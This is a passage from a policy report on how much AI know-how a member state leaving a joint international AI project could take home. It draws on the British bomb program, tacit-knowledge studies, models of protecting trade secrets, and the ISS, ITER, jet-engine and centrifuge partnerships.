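At first sight, what the British knew after the war closely matches what the compartments had let them see. Penney's team could follow a design they had seen, while the engineers who had been kept out of Hanford made expensive mistakes. Plutonium metallurgy at Los Alamos was closed to the British, and it was one of the clearest gaps in their knowledge when they began their own work.

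Gaseous diffusion is harder to fit to that explanation. British scientists had pioneered much of it and had advised on the American plant, and a Welsh firm made the nickel powder for the barriers. But the British plant produced highly enriched uranium about two years after Windscale produced plutonium. The government had put the cheaper plutonium route first. Even knowing how diffusion worked, Britain still had to build the plant, which was the most complicated piece of engineering in the program. A new plant that supplied it with uranium gas worked so badly that it needed a £250,000 redesign.

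Money and staff were short everywhere. Britain spent £44 million on nuclear weapons facilities between January 1946 and March 1953, or less than $180 million at the wartime exchange rate. Ord puts American spending in the last three years of the wartime program at $1.8 billion. The figures don't cover the same things, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Penney first asked for 220 people but needed nearly 500, and finding him a suitable site took months. Uranium was less of an obstacle. The wartime ore had gone to the United States, but the two countries shared new supplies equally from March 1946 until the end of 1947, which gave Britain a stockpile, though it still had to cancel a reactor in 1949.

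Earlier plutonium might not have brought the test forward much either. Builders handed over the plutonium processing building at Penney's new site only in April 1952, and the first explosive lenses arrived the same year. Managers may have timed both to match the reactors, so these dates don't settle the question. Still, what the Americans withheld probably explains no more than a modest part of the nearly six years between the decision and the test.

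The exclusion also strengthened the case for a separate British bomb. Resentment of the 1946 Act contributed to the decision in January 1947 to build one, though the wish for a bomb was older. Gowing (1964), in *Britain and atomic energy, 1939-1945*, judged that the idea of an independent deterrent was already well established by the time of the Quebec Agreement. In 1949 the Americans offered to make bombs available for British use if Britain stopped making its own, but the British government refused to depend on another country for so important a weapon.

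The British experience suggests that a team leaving a joint AI project could rediscover much of what its partners had kept from it, if it had people from the central design work and samples of the product. This is an inference from one case, and how long the rediscovery would take is uncertain. Britain filled the gaps in its knowledge while it built the reactors and chemical plants it needed, so much of the relearning added no delay. A state that already had enough chips would not have to wait for construction, so whatever it still had to work out would delay it directly.

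## Which AI know-how can be withheld from project staff

Groves could keep the British out of Hanford because a physicist working on implosion at Los Alamos did not need to know how a production reactor worked. A joint AI project would find it harder to divide knowledge this way, because the people who choose the training data, design the network and keep the chips running all work on the same model, often in the same codebase. The project would have to decide who needs each asset. Need-to-know rules will be most effective for assets that are too large to remember and that only a few people use every day.

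### What counts as an insight

In their report for the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insight" broadly to cover know-how about pretraining, post-training and running a finished model, including both ideas and working implementations of them. The term excludes weights and raw datasets. It also excludes ideas that are already public, unless a developer has built them into its own implementation.

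Algorithmic insights save computing power. By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a state missing two years' worth of insights would need about eight times as much computation for the same result.

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine insights this way because staff need them in code, documents, chat messages and meetings. A thief could copy the program that contains a training recipe, steal the internal report on it or get one of the report's writers to talk. Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Experts at RAND's workshop said the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most of today's language models, was so compact that it could have leaked through an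 overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they are only one model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A departing member state would already have some of the engineers, because its own returning staff would bring the insight home.

Some insights are hardly worth withholding, because outsiders can work them out from the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Once a company sells one, its competitors know that the approach works. A project gains more by restricting who knows about a subtle training trick, which may not be detectable from the model's behavior.

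### The assets compared

The table below gives rough judgments. Its entries on daily use are inferences from how developers usually organize the work, and would vary by project.

| Asset | Size | Can one person remember it? | Who needs it daily | Useful without the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | About two terabytes for a trillion weights | No | A few engineers who run the servers | Yes, with the code that runs them and enough chips |
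| Training dataset | Tens of terabytes | No | Data engineers | Yes, to a team that can train its own model |
| Data mix and filtering rules | A few pages | Yes | Data engineers and the planners of training runs | Partly, if the team can collect similar data |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Thousands of tasks and graders | No, but their designers remember how they work | Post-training teams, each for its own tasks | Yes, even with somebody else's base model |
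| Architecture | A few pages | Yes | Most researchers and infrastructure engineers | Partly, since it needs data and a training method |
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | A page or two | The important ones | Staff who launch large runs | Not very, since they suit one design and size |
| Infrastructure code | Tens of thousands of lines or more | No, but its main tricks are easy to remember | Most engineers | Yes, on similar chips |
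| Records of failed experiments | Thousands of entries | Only the main lessons | Researchers choosing what to try next | Yes, since they save another team the same trials |
| Research judgment | Nothing to measure | It exists mainly in memory | Everyone who plans research | Yes, if its holder has chips to work with |

Weights are the easiest asset to withhold from staff. Researchers need to give the model tasks and measure how well it does them, and the project's software can allow that without letting anyone open the weights file. Only the engineers who maintain the servers need more access than that. Strict limits also protect some of the project's methods, which someone could work out by studying the weights.

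The training data is too large for anyone to memorize. The Pile, a public dataset from 2020, takes up 800 gigabytes, and ten trillion tokens of text at about four bytes each would take up 40 terabytes. A departing team could collect much of the same text from the web again, but it would have more trouble replacing licensed archives and examples that experts wrote for the project. The data mix and filtering rules can noticeably change how well the model performs, and a data engineer who remembers them can spare a new team many trial runs.

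Reinforcement-learning environments are fairly easy to divide between teams. Someone who builds programming tasks doesn't need the graders for biology tasks, so the project could give each team access only to its own environments. The designers would still remember how to build good tasks and how earlier models had cheated on them. This knowledge could be especially useful to a state that leaves, since post-training methods are relatively cheap and work on models that other developers have released. A state that couldn't afford to pretrain a model could download one and improve it with what its staff had learned.

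Architecture is much harder to keep from staff. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network sends each fragment of text through only some of its parts. The engineers who spread such a model across thousands of chips have to know how it chooses those parts, because their code has to move the data accordingly. The engineers who later serve the model to users need to know this too. The project could not build the system if it hid the architecture from all of them.

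Hyperparameters are settings such as how much the training program adjusts the weights at each step. The project could share the settings for its largest run with only a few people, but those exact numbers would be of little use to a team with a different architecture or dataset. Such a team would gain more from a rule for choosing good settings as a model grows, and anyone who plans experiments is likely to learn that rule.

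The infrastructure code is too long to memorize, and most engineers need at least part of it every day. Many of the ideas in it are simple, such as saving memory by having the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Researchers published that idea years ago. A former project engineer who knew such methods would still have to write and debug the code that makes them work together, which could take a new team many months.

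Records of failed experiments may be more valuable than they seem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computation for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the hardware is used for many models and experiments, but they suggest that the final run can be a small part of the cost of finding a good recipe. A project could restrict access to its database of experiments, but staff could still easily remember that a method failed at scale and tell others.

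### What staff know but cannot write down

Research judgment is a kind of tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the 1950s and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how they keep their balance, and a written explanation would not be enough to teach someone else.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed staff at five North American laboratories. He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded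 had learned through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff. Of the twelve main transfers of knowledge he traced, four involved people moving for a long period.

In the early articles, this was partly deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But even open hosts couldn't pass on everything, because they didn't know which details mattered. *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, gives the example of a large capacitor that had to sit close to the laser's top electrode. Anyone who had visited a working laser would build a frame to hold it there. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put such a heavy part on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

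One British laboratory building a laser received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins estimated that cooperation between British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this problem.

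Many of these laboratories also protected themselves without openly refusing anyone. They let visitors look around and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without the important detail. A joint AI project could treat occasional visitors from member states the same way, but this would not work on someone who had spent two years on the team and knew what to ask.

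In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if weapon design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again could not simply copy earlier designs and would have to reinvent a good deal.

They base this partly on how badly Los Alamos's founders underestimated the work. By April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea of an atomic bomb to new recruits in five lectures. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, that the first plans for the laboratory provided for only 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The staff had to learn how to shape plutonium, cast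 explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set off all the detonators almost simultaneously. The physicists' early work on implosion was too formal and mathematical, and much of their intuitive grasp of the problem came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids.

With computers, American weapon designers still needed judgment to know when to trust a result. By the late 1980s their programs had 100,000 to a million lines of code, but the designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs left out important physics and that a prediction was "pretty good" if the actual explosive yield came within 25% of it.

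There is evidence on the other side. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. But they did not have to build the bomb, and most of the difficulties MacKenzie describes arose in the building.

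A state that obtained only the project's documents would struggle to use some of them, much as the British laboratories struggled with the laser articles. But when a member leaves, its staff take home the tacit knowledge that makes the documents usable. The project can close their accounts and demand their notebooks the same day, but it cannot take back the skills they learned through practice. It can only limit those skills beforehand, by deciding which staff do which work.

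AI research may depend less on tacit knowledge than laser building did. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't make it work and gave up. Software is easier to copy exactly, and the same training code on the same kind of chips should give much the same result, so an AI project's files probably contain more of its know-how than a laser laboratory's drawings did. Experience still matters when something changes. An engineer who has watched many training runs may see from a graph that one is about to fail, or suspect that a good result comes from a faulty test. These points about AI are inferences from how the work is done, as nobody has repeated Collins's laser study inside a frontier lab.

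### What researchers take to a new employer

For its 2026 report, RAND asked twenty experts in AI and security how insights might leak. They rated the risk from former employees as high even when the adversary was an amateur, whom RAND defines as roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. They worried more about people than about hacking, including staff who accidentally reveal something in casual conversation or a conference talk. The ratings measure how easily an adversary could learn something, not how much it would improve the adversary's next model, so they support restrictions on staff but don't show how much those restrictions would achieve.

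A former employee's value probably also depends on what he did in his old job. Collins later added that nobody in his study had built the laser with help from a go-between who hadn't built one himself. If AI is similar, a state would learn less from an official who sat on the project's board than from an engineer who ran its training jobs, even if the official had seen more secret documents. Clearance level alone would then be a poor guide to how much a departing member could pass on.

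How much a team can rebuild without insiders is also uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that two of DeepSeek's models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation and budget. They attribute this at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation. DeepSeek evidently didn't need all of its American competitors' secrets. But it combined published research with its own inventions and distillation, so this case can't show how far publications alone would have taken it.

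Many insights that were once worth guarding are now public. RAND's examples include the transformer, mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. The list is bound to favor published ideas, since outsiders can't name the ones that companies have kept secret. Still, a departing state would need its returning staff mainly for recent, unpublished methods and for the experience of making the published ones work together at scale. Strong teams may also discover secret methods independently. According to Collins, a British government laboratory and a French one built an advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians.

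### If AI agents do more of the research

Developers increasingly leave parts of their research to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That September, it reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic measured this itself, with its own models as raters, and "led" still means work under human supervision. Writing most of the code also doesn't mean having most of the know-how, since the person who decides what to build and checks the result may learn as much as whoever writes the code.

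If the trend continues, some know-how may move from staff memory into logs and agent records, although this is an inference that no study has yet tested. An engineer who spends a week finding out why a training run keeps crashing goes home knowing how to deal with such crashes. If an agent finds the cause overnight and the engineer only approves the fix, he may remember little, while the agent's log contains every attempt and its result. A national contingent that had mostly supervised agents might take home less hands-on skill than the same number of engineers would today.

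This would help a project worried about members leaving, because it can lock logs and revoke an agent's access to old records, which it can't do with a person's memory. However, someone could copy all the records at once. If a thousand agents each wrote one megabyte of notes a day, they would produce 365 gigabytes in a year, which fits on a portable drive. The notes would include many of the failures and small discoveries that staff used to pass on only in conversation, so a single theft could reveal far more than any one engineer remembers.

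AI agents can also carry information between compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may show users material they aren't permitted to see. Similarly, if the project trains its assistant on internal research papers, the assistant could reveal their contents even to staff who can't open the papers. The project would therefore need to give each agent no more access than the person it is working for, and keep the most sensitive methods out of the training data for shared tools. Either restriction makes the agents less useful, since much of the benefit of using AI for research comes from letting it read everything.

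A departing state might also use AI agents to make up for what its staff don't know. If commercial models can already do much of an AI company's research, a state that can rent them could use them to work through the published literature and repeat many of the experiments whose results it lacks. Its success would depend on how many chips it could use for the experiments and on whether the companies, or their governments, continued to sell it access.

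## How much a departing national team can put back together

A joint AI project could limit each engineer to a small part of the recipe and still give away nearly all of it when a member state leaves, because the departing staff can pool what they know. How much they can reassemble depends mainly on how many of them there are, unless the project also limits what each national team knows as a group.

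### What thirty people know together

Suppose the recipe has 20 parts and each person knows 2 of them, assigned at random. The chance that a given person doesn't know a given part is 0.9, so the chance that nobody in a group of n people knows it is 0.9^n. The group's expected share of the recipe is therefore 1 − 0.9^n. On average, five people together know about 8 parts, and thirty know about 19.

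The thirty also have a fair chance of knowing the complete recipe between them. Treating the parts as independent puts that chance at (1 − 0.9^30)^20, or about 0.4. The parts aren't quite independent, because someone who knows two of them doesn't know any others, but an exact calculation gives nearly the same result.

| Staff in the contingent | Expected parts known, 2 per person | Expected parts known, 1 per person | Expected parts known, 2 per person, with 5 parts closed to the whole contingent |
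|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| 30 | 19.2 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| 60 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 15.0 |

Even under a severe restriction that halved what each person may know, thirty people would still hold almost 16 parts, and sixty would hold 19. Limits on individuals protect the project much better against members with small teams than against those with large ones. A country with five engineers would leave without most of the recipe, but the rule would barely reduce what a country with sixty could take.

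Real contingents could do better than these figures. A government that steered its staff into the right teams would need only ten people to cover all 20 parts. Engineers also change teams. One who has worked in two may know 4 parts, so fifteen such engineers know about as much as thirty who never moved.

The project can set a firm limit on what a national team takes home only by closing some parts to the whole team. If it keeps all of one country's staff out of 5 of the 20 parts, that country can't take home more than 15, however many staff it has. The security office would have to track what each country's staff know and turn down some well-qualified people because of their nationality.

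### Keeping the project alive after an exit

The project must be able to continue when any member leaves. If only one member's staff know a part, no other member can take it, but the project loses it when that member leaves. People from at least two member states must therefore know each part.

With three members and three parts, the project can give each part to a different pair. Suppose the members are Canada, Germany and Japan:

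| Part of the recipe | Canada | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data methods | Knows | Knows | Closed |
| Pretraining | Closed | Knows | Knows |
| Post-training | Knows | Closed | Knows |

Each country lacks one part of the recipe. If Germany withdraws, it leaves without the post-training methods, while Canada still knows the data methods and Japan still knows how to pretrain. But any two members that leave together know the whole recipe between them. If Canada and Germany left, they would have all of it, and Japan would be left without the data methods.

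Joint exits are less damaging when the project has more members. With four members and six parts, each known to a different pair, two departing members would still lack the part that only the other two know. But the project would lose the only people who know the part those two shared. If every part has to survive any one member's exit, at least two members must know each part, so all the members but one can always reassemble the recipe.

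The scheme also gets harder to maintain after a member leaves. After Germany's exit, Canada and Japan would each be the only holder of one part. With only two members left, the project could survive another departure only if each taught the other what it had withheld, and then both would know every part.

Somebody must also decide how the data, pretraining and post-training fit together. If that person comes from a member state and needs the details of all three parts, the scheme won't keep the full recipe from that state. It works only if the chief designers can do their job with summaries and test results, which may not be enough when a training run goes wrong. Cryptographers can split the key to a weights file so that one piece is useless alone, but people who know two thirds of a recipe can start work on the rest.

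### Employees who leave as a group

Companies have a similar problem when employees might take a secret process to a rival. *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection* (Baldwin and Henkel, 2015) models an employer that has a monopoly worth V and must share its secret with N people. The law can't stop them from using it elsewhere. Each person is trustworthy with probability t and will otherwise leave if it pays. If someone sets up a rival, each of the two firms is worth αV, where α is less than one half.

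The employer has three options:

- **Trust everyone.** The monopoly survives only if all N people are trustworthy, so the expected value is [t^N + α(1 − t^N)]V.
- **License the secret.** The employer sells it to a second firm before hiring anyone. This gives up the monopoly but brings in 2αV, and employees have nothing to gain by leaving because the market has room for only two firms.
- **Pay for loyalty.** Since one defector is enough to end the monopoly, each person must receive as much as a defector could earn. This leaves the employer with (1 − Nα)V.

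Suppose the monopoly is worth 100 and each of two competing firms would be worth 25. With thirty employees who are each 99% likely to be trustworthy, trusting them is worth about 80 and licensing is worth 50. If each is only 95% likely to be trustworthy, trusting them is worth about 41, so licensing is better. Paying all thirty employees 25 each would cost 750, far more than the monopoly is worth.

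The calculation changes if employees form a clan, a group with shared values whose members act together. Baldwin and Henkel mention nationality as one feature an employer might use to identify a clan. If all thirty people belong to one clan that is 95% likely to be trustworthy, the employer faces one decision instead of thirty, and trusting them is worth about 96. Loyalty pay also becomes affordable, because the clan would have to share the 25 it could earn by leaving.

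Dividing the secret into modules similarly helps by reducing the number of people who know each one. It helps more when each module is worth little without the others. In the eighteenth century, Augustus of Saxony protected his monopoly on European porcelain by imprisoning its inventor in a fortress. When the inventor was dying, Augustus had him teach one successor the formula for the paste and another the formula for the glaze. In the 1960s, Michelin separated steel-belt production from radial-tire production and did not rotate staff between them, so only a handful of senior managers knew the whole process.

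Clans and modules work well together only if each clan stays inside one module. If a clan's members are spread across several modules, they can pool what they know and recreate much of the system. Baldwin and Henkel write that a dispersed clan "de-modularizes the system to some degree", as happens in the pooling calculation above.

A national contingent resembles a clan in that its staff may leave together on one government's decision. It is also fairly realistic to assume that the law gives no protection against a sovereign state that has left, though a treaty might change that. But the contingent may be less united than a clan, since some engineers could resign from their national service and stay. The project might keep a good deal of know-how by making that easy.

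The three options transfer less well. Loyalty pay might persuade individuals to stay, but it wouldn't stop a government from withdrawing for political reasons, and it is irrelevant to a member that the others expel. Licensing protects an employer's income by giving up exclusivity, which doesn't help a project that wants to keep the recipe from others for safety reasons. The project also has no separate owner who could decide whom to trust, because the possible defectors are among its owners.

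Another difference is that a joint project might struggle to continue after a member leaves. Baldwin and Henkel's employer does best when each clan has its own module, and it stays in business after a defection. If a joint project gave each country its own module, a departing member would take few of the others' secrets but could leave the project with nobody who understood that country's part.

### How companies have split research across borders

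Multinational companies set up research labs in China and India despite weak protection of intellectual property there. *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Zhao, 2006) argues that they do this because they can hire underused talent safely if the results are valuable mainly when combined with knowledge kept inside the firm.

In a 2003 draft of the study, Zhao describes interviews with researchers and managers at multinational labs in Beijing and Shanghai. Few of the researchers seemed worried about imitation. Some said outsiders lacked the expertise to copy their work, and others asked why anyone would want to. Low-level software written at Intel's lab ran only on Intel chips, and a Microsoft team's method for editing home videos became part of a Windows program. When a project came close to a commercial product, the company might watch it more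 closely or move it to another country.

Zhao then looked for the same pattern in US patents that 1,567 American companies applied for from 1993 to 2001. If a company's later patents often cited one of its earlier ones, Zhao took this as a sign that the earlier technology was mainly useful inside the company. In the 2004 version, *Doing R&D in Countries with Weak IPR Protection*, inventions from foreign labs were 20% to 30% less likely than American ones to be cited this way. For labs in countries with weak protection, this gap almost disappeared. Companies that did research in those countries also had more closely linked patents overall, after Zhao allowed for company size.

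The results fit the idea that companies deliberately send abroad work that is hard to use alone. They don't show how much knowledge leaked, because Zhao measured only citations. Zhao also acknowledges that the pattern could instead exist because inventors in less developed countries had to rely more on the parent company's knowledge.

A joint AI project would lack two of the conditions that made this work. The companies had a headquarters that kept the complementary knowledge and put the pieces together. If one member state played that role, the arrangement would protect the project from every member except that one. Zhao's model also assumes that leaks are independent, so if one part has a 10% chance of leaking and another has a 40% chance, there is only a 4% chance that both leak. But if a national team has people working on both parts, its departure releases both at once.

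Companies with secrets to protect don't always divide knowledge this strictly. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) examines HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm, through internal documents and interviews with five staff at one site, from a research engineer to the lab director. The lab had decided some years earlier to keep as much information as possible open to its employees because it thought the exchange of ideas was worth the risk. It applied need-to-know mainly to information from clients and other partners, and most strictly to government material, some of which it kept on machines with no network connection.

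For one software project, HP Labs marked each copy of the source code so that it could trace a leak to the copy's recipient. Staff found the method effective, but it delayed distribution of the code and lengthened the project. More generally, staff complained more that security rules slowed research than that they made it worse. Five interviews are too few to establish how common this is, and the researchers who conducted them call for further work.

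HP Labs relied mainly on trust, with legal action as a last resort. Several interviewees said that someone responsible for a serious breach could lose their job and might not find another at a similar company. That threat would do little to deter an engineer whose government had called him home and wanted to hear what he knew. Tracing a leak would also be pointless if the state had already announced that it was leaving.

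### When the missing parts can be guessed

All these schemes assume that the recipe can be divided into separate parts and that people who know some parts can't work out the others. Neither assumption is certain. Even at HP Labs, staff thought competitors might infer the company's business strategy from the subjects it was researching.

Baldwin and Henkel begin with a one-module system, in which every design decision affects all the others and everyone needs all the relevant knowledge. In AI development, the architecture and the code that runs it come close to this, while the graders for different kinds of task are easier to separate. Zhao found that information technology projects were usually easier to split than those in traditional industries, though this finding long predates today's language models.

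Guessing can undo much of what the project gains by withholding parts of the recipe from a national team. Suppose a departing state lacks 5 of the 20 parts and has an even chance of working out each one within a year. After that year it would have 17.5 parts on average, but only about a 3% chance of having all 20. If its chance of working out each part were 90%, its chance of having all 20 would be 59%. These figures treat the guesses as independent and could be too low if solving one problem revealed the answer to another.

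A departing state may not need every part. Baldwin and Henkel use a number between 0 and 1 to measure how much the parts depend on each other. At 0, each part is valuable alone, so a state with 15 of 20 equal parts would get 75% of what the full set is worth to it. At 1, it would get nothing until it had all 20. At 0.5, it would get 37.5%.

AI recipes are probably nearer the lower end, although this is an inference. Unglazed Meissen porcelain would have sold for little, but a state without the project's data mix could use a published one and accept a weaker model or a larger computing bill. A state with only the post-training methods could apply them to a model someone else had released. IBM had a similar problem in the 1960s with its System/360 computer, which let customers attach disk drives and printers as separate modules. Many IBM engineers left for new firms that made compatible equipment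 without having to build a whole computer.

The number of closed parts is therefore a poor measure of how well the project has protected itself. The project would do better to close the parts that are hardest to guess and have no good public substitute, provided that the national team can work without them. It could test its choice before anyone leaves by giving a few engineers everything one country knows, along with some chips and a deadline, and asking them to fill in the rest. If they succeeded in a few weeks, those restrictions would not be worth the trouble they cause.

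## Dividing the work by country or mixing the teams

A joint AI project can organize its laboratory by country or by function. If it organizes by country, each member state gets a national module, a self-contained part of the work that only that state's staff carry out. The other partners see only the interface, meaning what goes into the module, what comes out and how the result must behave. If it organizes by function, staff from several states work together in each team, such as data or reinforcement learning.

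With national modules, a departing state takes few of its partners' secrets, but the others have to work out its part from the code and documents left behind. With mixed teams, a departure removes some people from every team, and their colleagues carry on. But the departing staff have between them worked on everything, so based on the pooling calculation, even thirty of them could probably reassemble most of the recipe.

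Governments have no experience with either arrangement in frontier AI, but they have tried versions of dividing the work by country on a space station, a fusion reactor, jet engines and uranium plants.

### What the space station partners have to tell each other

The International Space Station has five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments that counts as one partner. Their 1998 agreement appears in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). Each partner designs and owns the parts it provides, and can usually make design decisions alone if they concern only those parts. The United States leads the overall engineering and integration and sets the overall safety requirements.

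The agreement sorts technical data by purpose. Partners normally exchange without restrictions whatever data they need for interface, integration and safety. A country that builds a laboratory for the station, for example, has to know the shape of the docking port and the voltage of the power supply, but not how a partner machined the port. When integration or safety requires detailed design or manufacturing data, the owner should transfer that too, but can mark it. The recipient may use marked data only for station work unless the owner agrees otherwise in writing. Partners transfer classified data only if both sides agree, and no partner has to break its own export laws.

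A marking restricts what the recipient may do with a design, but not what the recipient's engineers learn from it. Unless the sender specifies otherwise, any data it gives the European Space Agency also counts as sent to all eleven European partner states listed in the agreement and to the agency's designated contractors.

The duty to protect data normally continues after a state withdraws. The agreement also describes Canada's contribution, the robotic arm and related equipment, as essential. If Canada left, it would have to give the United States the drawings, software, spare parts and tools needed to keep using that equipment. Canada can therefore keep its detailed designs to itself only while it remains a partner.

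Some modules are so important that having their drawings would not make up for losing them. In July 2022 Russia announced that it would leave the International Space Station after 2024, although its modules provided much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit. It later agreed to stay until 2028.

### Why ITER had to bring its organizations together

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The European Union covers five elevenths of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States cover one eleventh each. Members provide 84% of their contributions as finished components and 16% in cash, according to *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement* (2015). Each member has a Domestic Agency that agrees specifications with the central ITER Organization and hires manufacturers. The central organization credits the member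 with a fixed value for each component, but it doesn't manage or learn the actual cost, which may be several times higher.

Members chose this system largely to keep the spending and the industrial experience at home. They were not trying to keep secrets, and ITER's intellectual property rules favor sharing. But the arrangement shared the main feature of national modules, in that a central team had to assemble a machine from parts that other organizations controlled.

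By December 2013 the central organization had signed agreements for 82% of the components by value, and the project was running late. Its director-general, Motojima (2013), told a meeting in Washington that everyone involved had to act urgently to prevent further delays. An outside management assessment that year called the leadership "weak". It also found that the central staff did not see their success as dependent on that of the Domestic Agencies, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*.

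Fusion Power Associates reported that ITER's governing council approved reforms in February 2014 in response to all the assessment's recommendations. Bernard Bigot took over as director-general in March 2015. In ITER's annual report for 2014, he called the "profound integration" of the central team with the agencies the most important feature of his reorganization. A new executive board brought him and the agencies together to make decisions.

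In 2005 officials expected the American contribution to ITER to cost $1.122 billion and to be complete in 2013. By 2014 the estimates were $3.915 billion and 2032, according to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*. The increase and delay can't all be blamed on in-kind procurement, because nobody had built such a machine before and an influential senator was trying to end American participation. The reorganization didn't end the trouble either. In 2022 ITER announced that sections of the reactor's steel vessel had arrived with edges too misshapen to weld together as planned.

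ITER dealt with its integration problems by making its national organizations work more like one team. An AI project that started with strict national modules would probably face pressure to do the same whenever the modules didn't fit together, and each step in that direction would let members see more of each other's work.

### Engines with a closed core

A partner can own half of a product without seeing its most sensitive part. Kennedy (2019) recounts in *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* that in April 1970 executives of Snecma, a French state-owned engine maker, surprised General Electric (GE) by proposing that they develop an airliner engine together. GE wanted to use a core it was developing for the American B-1 bomber. The core is the hottest part of a jet engine, where a compressor squeezes air, a combustor burns fuel in that air, and a turbine uses the hot gas to drive the compressor.

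The US government refused an export license in 1972. The next year Flanigan proposed a compromise to President Nixon in *Revised Proposal for Export of the B–1 Bomber Engine to France*. GE would delay exporting the core until late 1974, take charge of integrating the engine and do the most sensitive testing in the United States. GE also offered the government $20,000 for each engine sold, since taxpayers had put about $100 million into the relevant part of the core. Nixon approved the license on condition that France agreed to protect the technology.

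GE and Snecma set up CFM International in 1974 to develop and sell the CFM56 engine, and split the revenue equally. GE handled the core and system integration, while Snecma made the fan, the low-pressure turbine and the gearbox, according to CFM International's *Success Built On Commitment*. For engines assembled in France, GE initially shipped the core to a locked room at Snecma's plant that even Snecma's president could not enter. GE employees attached the French parts there before the engine left the room for finishing.

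The secrecy didn't hurt sales. By 2019 the joint company was approaching 35,000 engines ordered or delivered. But the secrecy may have limited what Snecma learned. A report from the National Academies found that Snecma's share of the work met the best American standards, but that the company still lacked a complete technology base in advanced compressors, combustors and high-temperature turbines, the parts that make up a core. Snecma had been the weaker company in these areas from the start, so the secrecy may only have preserved an existing gap. Snecma later developed its own core for the Rafale fighter.

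GE was also better protected against a breakup. It already built complete engines and could have designed another fan, but Snecma would have had no core.

A stronger partner would not have accepted such terms. *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement* (Connor, 1976) gave President Ford his advisers' recommendation on a similar engine, the JT-10D. Pratt & Whitney would have 54% of the venture, Rolls-Royce 34%, and a German and an Italian company the rest. Rolls-Royce was one of the world's three leading engine makers, and the advisers knew it would reject a subordinate role. They recommended letting Rolls-Royce help design the core but keeping the smaller partners out of that work. Each company would receive only the core technology that its tasks required.

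Pratt & Whitney would also need government approval before it transferred certain technologies that the companies called their "Crown Jewels". The State Department thought this condition should apply only if Pratt & Whitney withdrew or declined to help develop a later version. That suggests the companies had planned for Pratt & Whitney to hand over those technologies at that point, so that work on the engine could continue if one partner left. As it turned out, Rolls-Royce left in 1977, and the two companies went on to build competing engines for the Boeing 757.

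A US-led AI project could perhaps insist on a closed core. Belfield suggests the Joint Strike Fighter program as a model, in which a lead contractor works with subcontractors from participating countries and allies have limited access. In a coalition of rough equals such as the one Leicht describes, no member would have an obvious claim to be the only one with access to the core.

### Centrifuges that the buyer may not open

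Black-box supply goes further, because the partner may use a whole component but may not open or study it. Europe's centrifuge makers adopted it because a gas centrifuge, which separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

In the early 2000s the French company Areva needed to replace an enrichment plant that had been running since 1979. According to the French Senate, it chose a technology that used less energy and belonged to its competitor Urenco. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had set up Urenco under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. Enerzine's *Areva et Urenco créent l'entreprise commune ETC* reports that the two companies put all their centrifuge development and manufacturing into a joint company, ETC, but continued to compete in selling enrichment. ETC supplied a plant for Areva in southern France and one for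 Urenco in the United States, where operators learn how to run the machines but not how to make them.

The governments used treaties as well as contracts. They signed a treaty with France in 2005, and Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes a 1992 treaty with the United States that allowed the American plant.

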